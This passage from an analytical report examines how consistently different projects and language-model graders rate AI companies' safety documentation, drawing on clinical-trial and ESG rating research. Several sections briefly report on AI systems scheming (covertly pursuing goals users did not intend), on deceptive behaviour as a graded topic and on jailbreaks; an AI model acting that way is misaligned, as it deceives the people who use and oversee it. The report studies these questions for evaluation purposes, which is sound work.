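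Medical researchers have measured agreement between reviewers item by item for years. Before combining the results of several clinical trials, reviewers read each trial's published report and judge how likely its methods are to have distorted the result. Many use the risk-of-bias tool from Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence, and rate the risk on each of seven topics as low, high or unclear. Like someone grading a system card, they depend largely on what the people who did the work chose to write down.

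*Agreement between the Cochrane risk of bias tool and Physiotherapy Evidence Database* compares the ratings that the same 74 physical therapy trials received in different reviews. This is the closest match to an outside team repeating a grade. *Applying the Risk of Bias Tool in a Systematic Review* uses weighted kappa to measure agreement within a single review of asthma drugs.

| Item | What the reviewer judges | Physical therapy: agreement | Physical therapy: kappa | Asthma: weighted kappa |
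|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence generation | Was the method of assigning patients random? | 85.1% | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Allocation concealment | Could staff predict the next patient's group? | 90.4% | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Blinding of outcome assessment | Did the people measuring results know who got what? | 70.2% | 0.53 | 0.62 (all blinding) |
| Selective reporting | Did the authors leave out unfavourable results? | 66.7% | 0.45 | 0.40 |
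| Incomplete outcome data | Could missing patients have distorted the result? | 61.6% | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Other bias | Is there any other serious problem? | 66.7% | 0.31 | 0.52 |

The top two items are the closest to presence indicators, because a reviewer can often settle them by finding a sentence about a computer-generated list or sealed envelopes. For incomplete outcome data, the reviewer can usually find the number of missing patients easily but then has to decide whether it is large enough to matter. In the physical therapy trials, raw agreement was 18 to 29 percentage points higher on the top two items than on incomplete outcome data, selective reporting and other bias.

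The largest of these gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. In the physical therapy trials, the 95% interval for kappa is 0.68 to 0.94 for allocation concealment and 0.20 to 0.53 for incomplete outcome data. In the asthma review, the intervals for sequence generation (0.74 to 0.98) and selective reporting (0.14 to 0.67) don't overlap either. *Effect of standardized training on the reliability* cites an earlier study that also found higher agreement on sequence generation (kappa 0.74) than on selective reporting (0.13).

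Blinding of patients and staff is an exception. Ratings from different physical therapy reviews had a kappa of −0.04 on it, even though it sounds easy to check. Patients usually know which exercises they are doing, so most trials may have received the same rating, which can lower kappa even when raw agreement is high. Reviewers may also have disagreed about whether to penalise a trial for something it could not avoid. FLI's reviewers faced a similar question when they graded companies that had published almost nothing about governance.

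The order of the items in these results probably carries over to AI documents, because graders in both settings can find the same sentence and still want different amounts of evidence. The comparison is weaker for selective reporting, since reviewers may also have to find the trial's original plan to see which results are missing, so some of their disagreement could come from that search.

The size of the gaps carries over less well. Cochrane's tool has three possible answers, while the FMTI has two and SaferAI seven. Trial reports describe completed studies and follow fairly settled conventions, whereas safety frameworks consist largely of promises about models that don't exist yet. Cochrane's tool also judges whether a trial's result is trustworthy, not just what was disclosed, so it is more like FLI's grading than the FMTI's. This may be one reason Cochrane reviewers often agree less than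 FMTI graders. In *Transdiagnostic Psychological Interventions for Symptoms of Common Mental Disorders*, a typical recent review, two reviewers initially agreed on 77.4% of ratings, with a kappa of 0.53, compared with 85.2% and 0.67 for the first FMTI.

Clearer rules may reduce disagreement. *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers* describes a research team that rated physical therapy trials without seeing the original Cochrane reviews' ratings, using decision rules it had written in advance. The team rated allocation concealment as low-risk only if the trial used a central office to assign patients, or if the report said the envelopes were sequentially numbered, opaque and sealed. If the report left out any of these three safeguards, the rating was "unclear". Raters could therefore check whether the report mentioned specific safeguards instead of judging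 whether concealment was adequate.

Agreement with the Cochrane reviewers was much higher than in earlier studies for allocation concealment, incomplete data, selective reporting and the overall rating, although the team still called reliability poor in the paper's title. The team suspected that its rules and intensive rater training were responsible, but could not separate their effects from those of other differences between the studies. *Effect of standardized training on the reliability* describes the team's plan to test whether training helps.

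Checklists can also make a grade less accurate. A trial could conceal its allocation properly and still be graded "unclear" because its authors forgot to mention that the envelopes were opaque. Similarly, under the FMTI's 2025 rule on reproducing evaluations, a company that describes its tests in great detail but doesn't publish the code and prompts gets a zero, the same as a company that describes nothing.

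## Do different grading projects reach the same verdict on the same company?

Only five companies appear in all three of SaferAI's study, FLI's Summer 2026 index and the 2025 FMTI. All three rank Anthropic first and xAI last of the five, but disagree about the companies in between, especially Google DeepMind and Meta. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. They report that AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's scorecard of AI companies' safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. FLI also puts Google DeepMind ahead, with 2.01 points to Meta's 1.32.

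Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each project assesses. SaferAI scores only the commitments in a company's framework. Meta's framework contains more explicit commitments on risk modelling and post-release monitoring, while Google DeepMind's uses more discretionary phrases. AI Lab Watch and FLI also consider things like safety research and model cards. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the assessments "complement rather than contradict each other". If the difference in scope were the whole explanation, other graders who looked only at the frameworks would agree with SaferAI.

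### The same frameworks with different graders

FLI's Safety Frameworks domain comes close to testing whether different projects give the same company the same grade. It uses four indicators that SaferAI developed, and SaferAI also gave FLI its underlying evidence for the Summer 2026 edition. FLI's own reviewers graded the domain in that edition and in Winter 2025. SaferAI graded it in Summer 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Google DeepMind falls behind OpenAI in latest safety review*.

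| Company | SaferAI's study | FLI Summer 2025 (SaferAI's grades) | FLI Winter 2025 | FLI Summer 2026 | New framework between the last two? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C | C+ | B- | yes |
| OpenAI | 33% | C | C+ | C+ | no |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | D+ | C- | yes |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | D+ | C+ | C | yes |
| xAI | 16% | D+ | D+ | D | no |

The Summer 2026 grades put the five companies in almost the same order as SaferAI's study. The only difference is that Google DeepMind and Meta swap places. Spearman's rank correlation summarises how well two orders match:

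ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of companies and d is the difference between a company's two ranks. The two ranks differ by one for Google DeepMind and for Meta, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Only five of the 120 possible orders of five companies match SaferAI's order this well or better, so a random order would agree this closely by chance about 4% of the time.

But three of the five companies had published new frameworks by then. Anthropic's Summer 2026 grade covered version 3.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. SaferAI scored version 2.2 of the policy and left out the Frontier Compliance Framework because it was less comprehensive. That framework describes large-scale harm in numbers, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. SaferAI had marked companies down for describing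 the risks they would accept in subjective words such as "severe", so some of the gap between 34% and a B- may reflect better documents.

The Winter 2025 edition is a fairer comparison because it probably covers the same frameworks as SaferAI's study, or nearly the same ones. FLI stopped collecting evidence on 8 November 2025, and Anthropic did not replace the version SaferAI scored until February 2026. The rankings match less closely in this edition. FLI's reviewers gave a C+ to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and a D+ to Meta and xAI. If tied companies share the average of their ranks, the correlation with SaferAI's order is about 0.58. Some of the drop comes from the ties, which can't be broken because FLI doesn't publish the unrounded averages. The ties don't explain the disagreement about Google DeepMind, though. SaferAI scored its framework slightly below Meta's, while FLI's reviewers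 graded the company a full letter above Meta.

SaferAI's explanation therefore covers only part of the disagreement. In Winter 2025, Google DeepMind led Meta by about one grade point on frameworks alone, about the same as its 0.98 lead across all six domains.

One likely reason is that SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers treated weak commitments differently. The institute noted that only Meta had thresholds based on outcomes, but also that its "trigger for mitigation is set too high". A grader following SaferAI's checklist would give Meta credit for defining thresholds, but an expert free to consider whether the thresholds would work might give it much less.

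### Did the grader change or the document?

OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025 and did not change between these editions. SaferAI gave it a C, and both of FLI's panels gave it a C+. Anthropic also went from a C to a C+ when FLI's reviewers took over from SaferAI, probably on the same document. FLI's reviewers seem to have graded the leading companies about one step more generously than SaferAI did.

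Google DeepMind rose by three steps at the same time, from D+ to C+. An improved framework probably doesn't explain the rise, because SaferAI gave the company 20% both in July 2025 and in its later study. If FLI's reviewers had only become one step more generous to everyone, Google DeepMind would have received a C-. The other two steps are the strongest sign of disagreement between graders in these comparisons.

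xAI's framework shows how much the grade can move between two FLI panels. It dates from August 2025, so both panels, which shared six reviewers, graded the same text, yet the grade fell from D+ to D. Because FLI rounds down, the average may have fallen by as little as 0.01 or by more than half a point. The reviewers may also have become stricter as other companies published fuller frameworks, despite the Future of Life Institute's absolute standards.

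Changes in the documents probably explain more of the shift in grades for Meta and Anthropic. Meta published a new framework in April 2026, and its grade rose from D+ to C-. Reviewers praised the framework's "strong threat modeling" but criticised its treatment of chemical and biological risks. Google DeepMind also updated its framework in April 2026, adding material on manipulation, misalignment and models that only its own staff use, but its grade fell from C+ to C. Reviewers objected that the company had weakened its commitment to pause.

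A cleaner comparison would use FLI's Summer 2026 grades and SaferAI's July 2026 ratings update, because both could cover the frameworks that companies published that spring. Both projects could also list the exact versions they graded, as FLI already does in its Summer 2026 grading sheets.

### Can 34% and a B- mean the same thing?

SaferAI and FLI use different scales, so Anthropic's two results may be closer than they look to a reader who takes a B- to mean about 80%, as it usually does in American schools. The Summer 2025 edition of the FLI index shows that one grader's judgment can look very different on each scale. That July, SaferAI gave Anthropic 35% and OpenAI 33% in its own ratings, and both had a C in the FLI index. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI scored between 18% and 22% and had a D+. Semafor reported in *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) that SaferAI's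 results showed even companies known for promoting safety were nowhere near having strong practices, a harsher verdict than most people would draw from a C.

SaferAI's scale is demanding because 100% represents what Stelling and colleagues think established industries such as aviation and nuclear power would expect, which they call an aspirational benchmark. A company that adopted the best practices of all the companies would score only 54%. Anthropic's 34% is 63% of that, and a B- (2.7) happens to be 63% of an A+ (4.3).

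| Company | SaferAI score as a share of 54% | FLI Summer 2026 grade as a share of an A+ |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 63% | 63% |
| OpenAI | 61% | 53% |
| Meta | 39% | 40% |
| Google DeepMind | 37% | 47% |
| xAI | 30% | 23% |

On this basis, no company's two results differ by more than about 10 percentage points. The match is partly luck, since FLI does not define an A+ as the best of current practice and several documents had changed. But it suggests that most of the apparent difference in level comes from where each project set the top of its scale, rather than from graders disagreeing about the companies.

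Microsoft's scores show how much the grading standard can affect a result. It got 75% in the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI Safety Policies*, an earlier scorecard that compared companies with a set of best-practice policies, and 18% from SaferAI. Microsoft lost points on the earlier scorecard mainly because its section on responsible capability scaling only referred to a policy that OpenAI was still developing. The two projects also graded different documents, so the standard isn't the only reason for the gap, but the gap doesn't represent a 57-point decline.

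Because of these differences, it rarely makes sense to compare scores or grades directly across projects. Comparing ranks is safer, and comparing written criticisms is often more useful. SaferAI and FLI's reviewers, for example, both found some useful threat modelling and weak governance at xAI, though SaferAI's score was 16% and FLI's grade was a D.

### Scope, measurement and weight

Investors have had a similar problem with ratings of how well companies treat the environment, their workers and society. *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), by Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon, compared ratings from six of the main agencies that sell them. The correlation between two agencies' ratings of the same companies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. Credit ratings from different agencies agree far more closely.

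Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon sorted the agencies' indicators into a common set of categories and divided the disagreement into three parts. Scope is what the agencies cover. One might include lobbying while another ignores it. Measurement is how they assess the same topic. One might judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of lawsuits. Weight is how much each category counts towards the total. Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for 6%.

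Nobody seems to have published such a calculation for AI safety grades, and five companies would be too few to make it reliable. The same split still helps explain the disagreement over Google DeepMind and Meta.

Scope explains much of the overall gap between Google DeepMind and Meta in FLI's Summer 2026 edition. Google DeepMind led by only one step on frameworks, but by a full letter grade or more in Risk Assessment, Current Harms and Information Sharing. SaferAI's ratings also suggest that scope matters. Semafor reported that Meta, which had scored half as much as Google DeepMind in SaferAI's October 2024 edition, overtook it in July 2025. The 2024 edition covered more than frameworks, so the narrower scope may have helped Meta, but Meta had also published a framework in the meantime.

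The weight given to each dimension can decide which of two companies with similar scores ranks higher. SaferAI weights its four dimensions equally. Google DeepMind beat Meta on risk treatment, 27% to 20%, but trailed it on the other three dimensions and by about 0.8 points overall. If risk treatment counted for 40% of the total instead of 25%, and the other three dimensions shared the rest equally, Google DeepMind would lead by about 0.8 points. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI also depends on the weights. OpenAI scored higher on identifying and analysing risks, and would lead by about 33% to 29% without the governance dimension.

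**Measurement** is the hardest to interpret because it can differ for two reasons. Projects may use different indicators for the same subject. On governance, for example, FLI looks at a company's legal structure and record with whistleblowers, while SaferAI looks at whether the framework names a risk officer or provides for audits. Graders may also score the same indicator differently after reading the same text.

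Only that last kind of difference is clearly rater disagreement. Scope, weights and the choice of indicators are decisions about what to grade, and an outside team following the same rubric would use the same ones. FLI's domains are a partial exception because its reviewers choose how much each indicator counts within a domain, so disagreement over weights there comes from the graders as well as the design. The Winter 2025 grade for Google DeepMind's framework could have come from either source, and FLI would need to collect separate grades for each of the four indicators to tell which.

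Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon also found that an agency's overall view of a company influenced how it scored individual categories. People who grade AI companies could easily be influenced in the same way. A reviewer who thinks of Google DeepMind as a serious research organisation may read "may be updated if deemed necessary" as sensible caution, and read similar words from Meta as evasion. SaferAI's checklist gives its researchers less room for this, but they still know which company wrote each document.

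### When one person does the grading

AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind four times Meta's score, but the numbers depend largely on one person's judgment. Stein-Perlman (2025) weights criteria by their importance for safety and how much signal they provide. On the scorecard's home page, he calls the scores and weights "largely judgment calls" and says he endorses "the words more than the numbers". In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, his announcement of the current version, he wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information. When someone in the discussion asked why the site had so many numbers, one reply was that they are much better than nothing.

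AI Lab Watch's scores come from one grader, so no agreement rate can be calculated. Readers can't tell which of his judgments another expert would share, or whether a 15-point gap is large enough to matter. Still, a single grader who has followed these companies for years may know more than a panel reading prepared summaries for a few days, and he applies the same standards to every company.

The difference from larger projects is smaller than it looks, because at SaferAI one researcher's initial scores, which colleagues then reviewed, account for 75% of a company's total. FLI averages scores from more people. Counting each project as one vote, with FLI and AI Lab Watch favoring Google DeepMind and SaferAI favoring Meta, would give one person's opinion the same weight as a panel's.

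### Is agreement between projects independent confirmation?

The projects also use one another's work. Besides using SaferAI's material on frameworks, FLI relies on AI Lab Watch's list of safety research for one of the four indicators in Existential Safety. Stelling and colleagues cite AI Lab Watch for the claim that xAI's Grok 4 exceeded danger thresholds from a draft of the company's framework. Two of the safety benchmarks in FLI's Current Harms domain come from the Stanford centre that produces the FMTI.

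Borrowing saves work and can improve quality, but it makes agreement less informative. Suppose two projects each have a 20% chance of ranking the weaker of two companies first. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong 4% of the time, and when they agree they will be right 94% of the time. Now suppose they share a file of quotations that misleads both of them 10% of the time, while each is still wrong 20% of the time overall. Both will be wrong about 11% of the time, and when they agree they will be right only about 86% of the time, not much better than the 80% for one project alone.

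It is therefore not very surprising that SaferAI and FLI's reviewers both put Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks at the top. If SaferAI's researchers missed a passage in Meta's framework, FLI's reviewers might never have seen it either. The disagreement over Google DeepMind is more informative, because shared evidence should have made the two groups' grades more similar.

FLI has named Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as its top three in three editions in a row. The repeated result adds little evidence, since most of the indicators and reviewers stayed the same. SaferAI's study instead ranked G42 third, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework.

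However, the shared material doesn't seem to have produced FLI's ranking. Two domains, Safety Frameworks and Existential Safety, borrow from SaferAI and AI Lab Watch. Averaging the published Summer 2026 letter grades without them gives Anthropic about 2.8, OpenAI and Google DeepMind about 2.2 each, and Meta about 1.2, so the top three stay the same. Google DeepMind also has a higher grade than Meta in all six domains, so no single borrowed domain explains its lead over Meta.

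The FMTI offers more independent support. Its team wrote its own indicators and gathered most of its own evidence. Its 2025 scores ranked the five companies, from highest to lowest, as Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI. FLI has the same top three companies, a match that would happen by chance one time in ten. The FMTI order has a rank correlation of 0.9 with FLI's overall order and 0.7 with SaferAI's.

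Both projects depend mostly on what companies publish, so their agreement doesn't confirm that these three companies are the safest. A company could rise in both indices by publishing more about its existing practices, without changing how it tests or trains its models.

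## Can language models grade safety documentation reliably?

Language models can grade documents cheaply and repeatably, but there is little evidence yet that their grades match those of careful human graders. When researchers in Japan compared model and human scores on AI policy documents, the models' scores differed more from people's scores than people's scores differed from one another. For now, models are more useful for finding evidence, as long as a person checks what they find.

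An LLM grader is a large language model that scores documents against a rubric. It could act as the independent second grader that SaferAI and AI Lab Watch lack, and it could grade a new system card on the day it appears.

### Automating every step

The AI Transparency Atlas, by Mamirov and colleagues, automates the whole procedure from search to final score. One of its subsections covers jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules. For each AI model it grades, the pipeline writes search queries about jailbreaks and sends them to Perplexity, a commercial search service, which returns passages from model cards, technical reports, blog posts and code repositories, with their sources. Three language models then read the passages separately and each choose a label: "Detailed" for specific and substantive information, "Mentioned" for superficial or vague information,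 or "Absent" if the passages contain nothing relevant. The pipeline takes the majority label, repeats the process for every other subsection, and adds up the results using fixed weights. Jailbreaks count for 4 points out of 100, and the model's release date for half a point.

Language models have to make the same judgments that divide human graders. The invented passage about outside experts who found "no significant uplift" would fall under chemical, biological and nuclear risks, worth 5 points. One model could label it "Detailed" because it says who did the testing, when, and what they found, while another could label it "Mentioned" because it doesn't name the experts or describe their methods.

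Grading 50 models cost less than $3, or under a tenth of a cent per label. The 2025 FMTI covered 13 companies and took its team a year, though that included designing the indicators and corresponding with the companies.

Mamirov and colleagues report no comparison with human scores. They write that they validated the pipeline on several kinds of model, but this shows only that it can process different styles of documentation, not that its labels are right. Their paper also doesn't name the three language models or specify how many points "Mentioned" earns. It cites a public code repository, where an outside team might find both.

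The paper gives no rule for three-way splits either. If each grading model independently chose the right label 80% of the time, and otherwise picked one of the two wrong labels at random, all three would choose different labels on about 5% of items. Grading 36 subsections for each of 50 models would produce about 86 such splits. Choosing the middle label, "Mentioned", would be a sensible rule, but a program could instead take the first grading model's answer.

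Even the number of subsections is unclear. The text gives 23, but the table of weights lists 36, which add up to 100 points. If the pipeline scored only 23, readers can't tell which 13 it left out or what happened to their points. An outside team could follow the general method but could not reproduce the published scores from the paper alone.

### How can xAI score both 80% and 14%?

The Atlas puts xAI at about 80%, level with Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta. The 2025 FMTI gave xAI 14 points out of 100, Meta 31 and Anthropic 46. xAI's two scores are about 66 points apart, but the rubrics reward such different things that a company could deserve both.

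| What the Atlas rewards | Points |
|---|---|
| Risks, safety tests and mitigations | 49 |
| Training data, architecture, model dependencies, hardware, software and energy | 25 |
| Basic facts, such as the model's version, inputs and outputs | 16 |
| Intended uses and users | 10 |

A company could earn 75 points on this rubric without disclosing anything about its training data, architecture or hardware. The FMTI has 34 indicators on what went into building a model and only 15 in its groups on risks and mitigations. Two of those 15 require the company to publish code and prompts. According to Mamirov and colleagues, xAI's model card for Grok 4.1 concentrates on refusals, resistance to attacks and dual-use risks, which the Atlas covers in the sections with the most points.

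The Atlas also gives partial credit, while the FMTI gives either a point or nothing. If "Mentioned" earned half credit, a company that published one vague sentence on every subject would score 50% on the Atlas and perhaps close to 0 on the FMTI.

The two projects probably graded different models too. The FMTI team scored Grok 3, xAI's flagship in May 2025. Mamirov and colleagues don't list the xAI models behind their score, but they reviewed a Grok 4.1 card from November 2025. The difference in search tools probably matters less, because the FMTI team's evidence on xAI already included an AI agent's findings. However, that agent searched only xAI's own pages, and Mamirov and colleagues describe no such limit, so the Atlas could credit xAI with facts that only outsiders had published.

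The rubrics alone could account for 61 of the 66 points if xAI earned full marks on risks, safety tests, basic facts and intended uses, but full marks are unlikely because most models did badly on some of these subjects. The 50 models together lost 148 of a possible 200 points on deceptive behaviour, 124 on hallucinations and 116 on child safety. The rubric, partial credit and a newer model probably explain most of the gap, and generous labelling may explain some of the rest. A person could check for generous labelling by labelling xAI's 36 subsections from the same passages, probably in less than a day.

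### Using an AI agent to look for evidence

In the 2025 FMTI, Wan and colleagues tested an AI agent that searched for evidence, while people decided the published scores. For each of 100 indicators and six companies, the agent, built on Anthropic's Claude 4, could run up to ten searches of the company's pages and read whole PDF documents. Its instructions included the indicator's definition, the criteria for a point and an example of a good disclosure. It returned a score of 0 or 1, its confidence, the evidence with links, a list of missing information and a justification. The team used the evidence and explanations but not the agent's scores.

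On average, the agent found more than the people on 13 indicators per company and the people found more on 8, but this varied by company. The difference was largest for Mistral, where the agent found more on 17 indicators and the people on 6. For Alibaba, each found more on 16.

People still checked every item because the agent returned irrelevant passages that looked relevant, a mistake human searchers rarely made. For example, an agent looking for the outside groups that tested a model might return a passage about outside experts who advised the company on policy. The agent's long answers left more room for such passages. The human searchers mostly erred by missing things, which the agent also did. Wan and colleagues found that telling relevant from irrelevant material often took deep expertise.

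The company response stage is also less likely to catch irrelevant passages than missed ones, since companies have no reason to challenge undeserved points.

The trial could also have tested an LLM grader. Wan and colleagues had the agent's 600 scores and their own scores for the same companies and indicators, but they compared only the evidence. Percent agreement and kappa for those 600 pairs would have shown how closely an LLM grader that did its own search matched human graders on a real index.

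Even perfect scoring can produce different grades if the evidence differs. When Naik and colleagues had language models rate code repositories, as described earlier, half of the levels changed when the evidence changed. A project that automates its search therefore has to keep the passages it found, or nobody can tell whether a grade changed because the company published something new or because the search engine returned different pages.

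### How close are models to human scores?

In *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026), Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani of Japan's AI Safety Institute compared how language models and people rate the similarity of AI safety policy documents. Most of the documents came from governments and international bodies rather than companies, but the task resembles grading a safety framework because a rater has to read loosely worded text and place it on a scale.

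The researchers paired a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute with each of nine other documents and compared each pair on 15 subjects, such as data quality and international cooperation. ChatGPT-5.2 first extracted what each document said on each subject. Five other models then summarised the two documents' positions and scored their similarity from 0 (mostly different) to 5 (nearly identical). Three AI safety researchers used the same scale to score the two pairs that included the White House's 2023 order on AI or its 2025 action plan.

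Semitsu and colleagues describe agreement among the three human graders as high, but their published scores show more mixed agreement. Pairs of graders gave the same score 46% of the time, and their scores differed by 0.78 points on average. Krippendorff's alpha, calculated from those scores with squared distances, is about 0.65. One grader gave a 0 on nine of the 30 items, while the other two each gave a 0 on only three. On the six items where that grader alone gave a 0, the others gave scores from 1 to 3. That grader may have applied the models' scoring rule, which set an automatic 0 when one document had nothing on the subject, while the others gave credit for partial overlap.

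The models' scores differed from the people's by 1 to 2 points on average, a poor result on a six-step scale. A rater who gave every item a 2 without reading the documents would have been 1.1 points off on average, and one who always gave a 3 would have been 1.2 points off. At best, the models were slightly closer to the people than that.

The models' instructions defined the six scores in a few words each, with no detailed rubric or examples, and Semitsu and colleagues think this is a likely cause of the gap. The models may also have been consistently too generous or too strict. That would be easy to correct, unlike misreading the documents, but the published averages don't show the direction of each difference, so they can't distinguish the two problems. At least two of the five models were small, with about 30 billion parameters, and stronger models might have done better.

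Two other features of the study could make the models look better than they are. The three people saw the machine-written summaries and comparisons before scoring, which may have pulled their scores towards the models'. Semitsu and colleagues also didn't test the extraction step. If ChatGPT-5.2 overlooked a passage, neither the people nor the other models would have known unless they went back to the document.

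The average gap between a model's grades and a person's depended more on the model than on the person. The gap with a given person varied by 0.43 to 0.70 points across models, compared with about 0.3 points across people for a given model. A project that graded documents with only one of these models would have published scores that depended heavily on which one it picked. Semitsu and colleagues conclude that their system should draft comparisons for people to review.

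### Repeated runs can agree and still be wrong

A language model can grade very consistently and still disagree with people. The clearest evidence comes from *Scheming in the wild* (2026), by Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. They collected social media posts in which users reported AI systems scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals that their users or developers did not intend. They then used a language model to score the evidence in each post from 0 to 9.

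To choose the model, Shaffer Shane and colleagues tested nine candidates on 52 posts that two human experts had also scored. The consensus score for each post was the average of the experts' two scores. If these were more than two points apart, the experts discussed the post first. Each model scored every post three times. The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

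| Comparison | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Each model with itself on another run | 0.81 to 0.98 |
| The two human experts with each other | 0.70 |
| Four models with the experts' consensus | 0.61 to 0.80 (0.77 for the best) |
| Four other models with the experts' consensus | 0.41 to 0.60 |
| The worst model with the experts' consensus | 0.21 to 0.40 |

Even the worst model's agreement with itself was at least 0.81, which is "almost perfect agreement" on the Landis and Koch scale. If a grading project ran that model three times and published only the agreement between runs, readers would not learn that experts would often give different scores.

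Consistency is still useful for comparisons over time. For example, an LLM grader could cheaply score the FMTI's 2025 disclosures against the 2024 indicators, to help separate the effect of stricter indicators from changes in disclosure. If the grader were slightly too generous in the same way on both sets of indicators, the error would largely cancel out.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with the experts' consensus about as well as another expert would have. Its kappa with the consensus was 0.77, compared with 0.70 between the two experts, but an average of two people's scores is easier to agree with than one person's scores because it contains fewer individual quirks. If a third expert agreed with each of the first two as well as they agreed with each other, the third expert's kappa with the average would be about 0.76. A grader who always gave the true score would have reached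 about 0.90.

Even that score may be slightly too high. Shaffer Shane and colleagues chose the model because it scored best of nine on the same 52 posts, so its score probably includes some luck. They also selected the posts to include examples of each type of scheming and posts with no evidence of it, and agreement would be higher if these were clear cases rather than borderline ones.

Human disagreement would limit a test on safety documentation in the same way. In 2025, two FMTI researchers initially agreed on 89.4% of items. If their mistakes were independent and equally common, each was right about 94% of the time, so a flawless LLM grader would match either one on only about 94% of items. A model that matched one researcher on 89% would do as well as the other researcher, but that figure wouldn't show whether the model or the researcher was right about the remaining 11%.

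The final scores would be a better test because the researchers set them after discussing their disagreements. But a model that matched these scores very closely might just have learned the team's habits, such as rounding half-points up in the first two editions.

### Is a majority vote more reliable?

A majority vote of three models is more accurate than a single model only if the models make different mistakes. Suppose each model answers 80% of yes-or-no items correctly. If their mistakes are independent, all three are right on 51.2% of items and exactly two are right on another 38.4%, so the majority is right about 90% of the time. Now suppose that misleading evidence leads all three to the wrong answer on 10% of items, and that the rest of their mistakes are independent. Each model is still right on 80% of items, but the majority is right on only 87%.

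| The three graders' mistakes | Majority is right | Right when all three agree | Items on which they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 90% | 98% | 48% |
| Half shared | 87% | 86% | 27% |
| All shared | 80% | 80% | 0% |

Shared mistakes do the most damage to items the graders agree on unanimously, which a busy team would be least likely to check. If people reviewed only the split votes, about 1% of all items would still be wrong if the graders' mistakes were independent, but about 10% would be wrong if half of the mistakes were shared.

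The Atlas's three models probably share many mistakes because they read the same passages. If the search misses the page on which a company describes its jailbreak tests, the passages will contain nothing relevant, and all three models will grade the company "Absent". An ambiguous subsection could also cause all three to make the same mistake. Giving each model its own search would make their mistakes more independent, though it would cost more.

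Research on how much voting helps is limited. Shaffer Shane and colleagues averaged the scores of pairs of models, and the best pair, Claude Opus 4.6 with GPT-5.4, did slightly worse than Opus 4.6 alone. This could be because the models made the same mistakes, or because a weaker model was averaged with a stronger one. The five models that Semitsu and colleagues tested didn't all make the same mistakes, since Qwen3 and Gemma 3 often gave different scores for the same item. The researchers recommend combining models or taking a majority vote, but they didn't test whether either would bring the scores closer to people's.

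Taking a vote across several runs of one model helps even less. If a model's scores have a kappa of 0.98 from one run to the next, nearly all of its mistakes recur, so voting can correct very few of them.

### What makes a better LLM grader?

A clear rubric in a simple prompt seems to help more than a complicated grading procedure. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (2026), Dev, Paskov and colleagues compared five autograder designs at RAND, an American research organisation. They used five models and four sets of answers that experts had already graded: essays, two kinds of biology task, and responses to attempts to get a model to do something harmful.

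The simplest design, a single rubric, worked best, reducing the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline autograders. Breaking the rubric into smaller criteria consistently did worse than simpler approaches. Two methods that refined the instructions automatically also did worse, and often added noise or overfitted to artificial test data. Giving the model a checklist may help with small models or long lists of criteria, but had no consistent advantage.

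None of these tasks involved safety documentation, so the results may not carry over. They do suggest that Semitsu and colleagues could have narrowed their gap with a better rubric. If errors are proportional to the length of the scale, a reduction of 9 to 25 percentage points would be worth about 0.5 to 1.25 points on their 0-to-5 scale. A reduction at the upper end could bring some of the models about as close to the human graders as the human graders were to one another.

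Dev and colleagues found that extra structure, such as splitting a grade into smaller questions and adding up the answers, did not necessarily make grades more accurate. This suggests caution about automating SaferAI's scale by replacing the choice between 25% and 50% with a dozen questions about detail and implementation. A project that tries this should compare it with a single prompt containing SaferAI's seven definitions, checking both against scores that people gave without seeing the model's answers.

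In several cases, the single-rubric grader matched or outperformed non-experts at less than a thousandth of the cost. That comparison came from a small pilot, and Dev and colleagues advise developers to check their graders against experts before using them. Checking against experts matters for safety documentation because the FMTI team often needed expertise just to decide whether a passage was relevant.

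The instructions can also correct a known bias. Shaffer Shane and colleagues noticed that early versions of their prompt produced inflated scores, so they told the model to choose the lower score when it was unsure between two, and listed common false alarms, such as jokes and ordinary errors. A prompt for grading documentation could list its own false alarms, such as a statement about an older model or a promise to publish something later.

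*LLJ Cards* (2026) proposes a standard card for reporting how a project used language models as judges. Its designers developed it for text summarisation, safety alignment and data labelling, and warn that it may not suit every other use. A card listing the models, the prompts and the rule for split votes would have answered most of the open questions about the Atlas's scoring.

### Writing for the grader

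Developers could learn to write documents that score higher with an LLM grader without disclosing more. Mamirov and colleagues acknowledge that companies might aim for a higher score instead of real transparency, for example by concentrating on the sections with the most points. They argue that this is difficult because a vague statement doesn't count as "Detailed" under their labels, and a document has to score well with three models instead of one.

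The second part of this argument is weak. If one language model rates a passage as substantive, the other two probably will too, especially if all three have the same instructions. Mamirov and colleagues also offer companies a live dashboard with a score for each subsection. Grading one model costs less than six cents, so a company with access to the pipeline could revise a draft and grade it again until every label improved. A company in the FMTI, by contrast, has to persuade people, in a process that happens about once a year.

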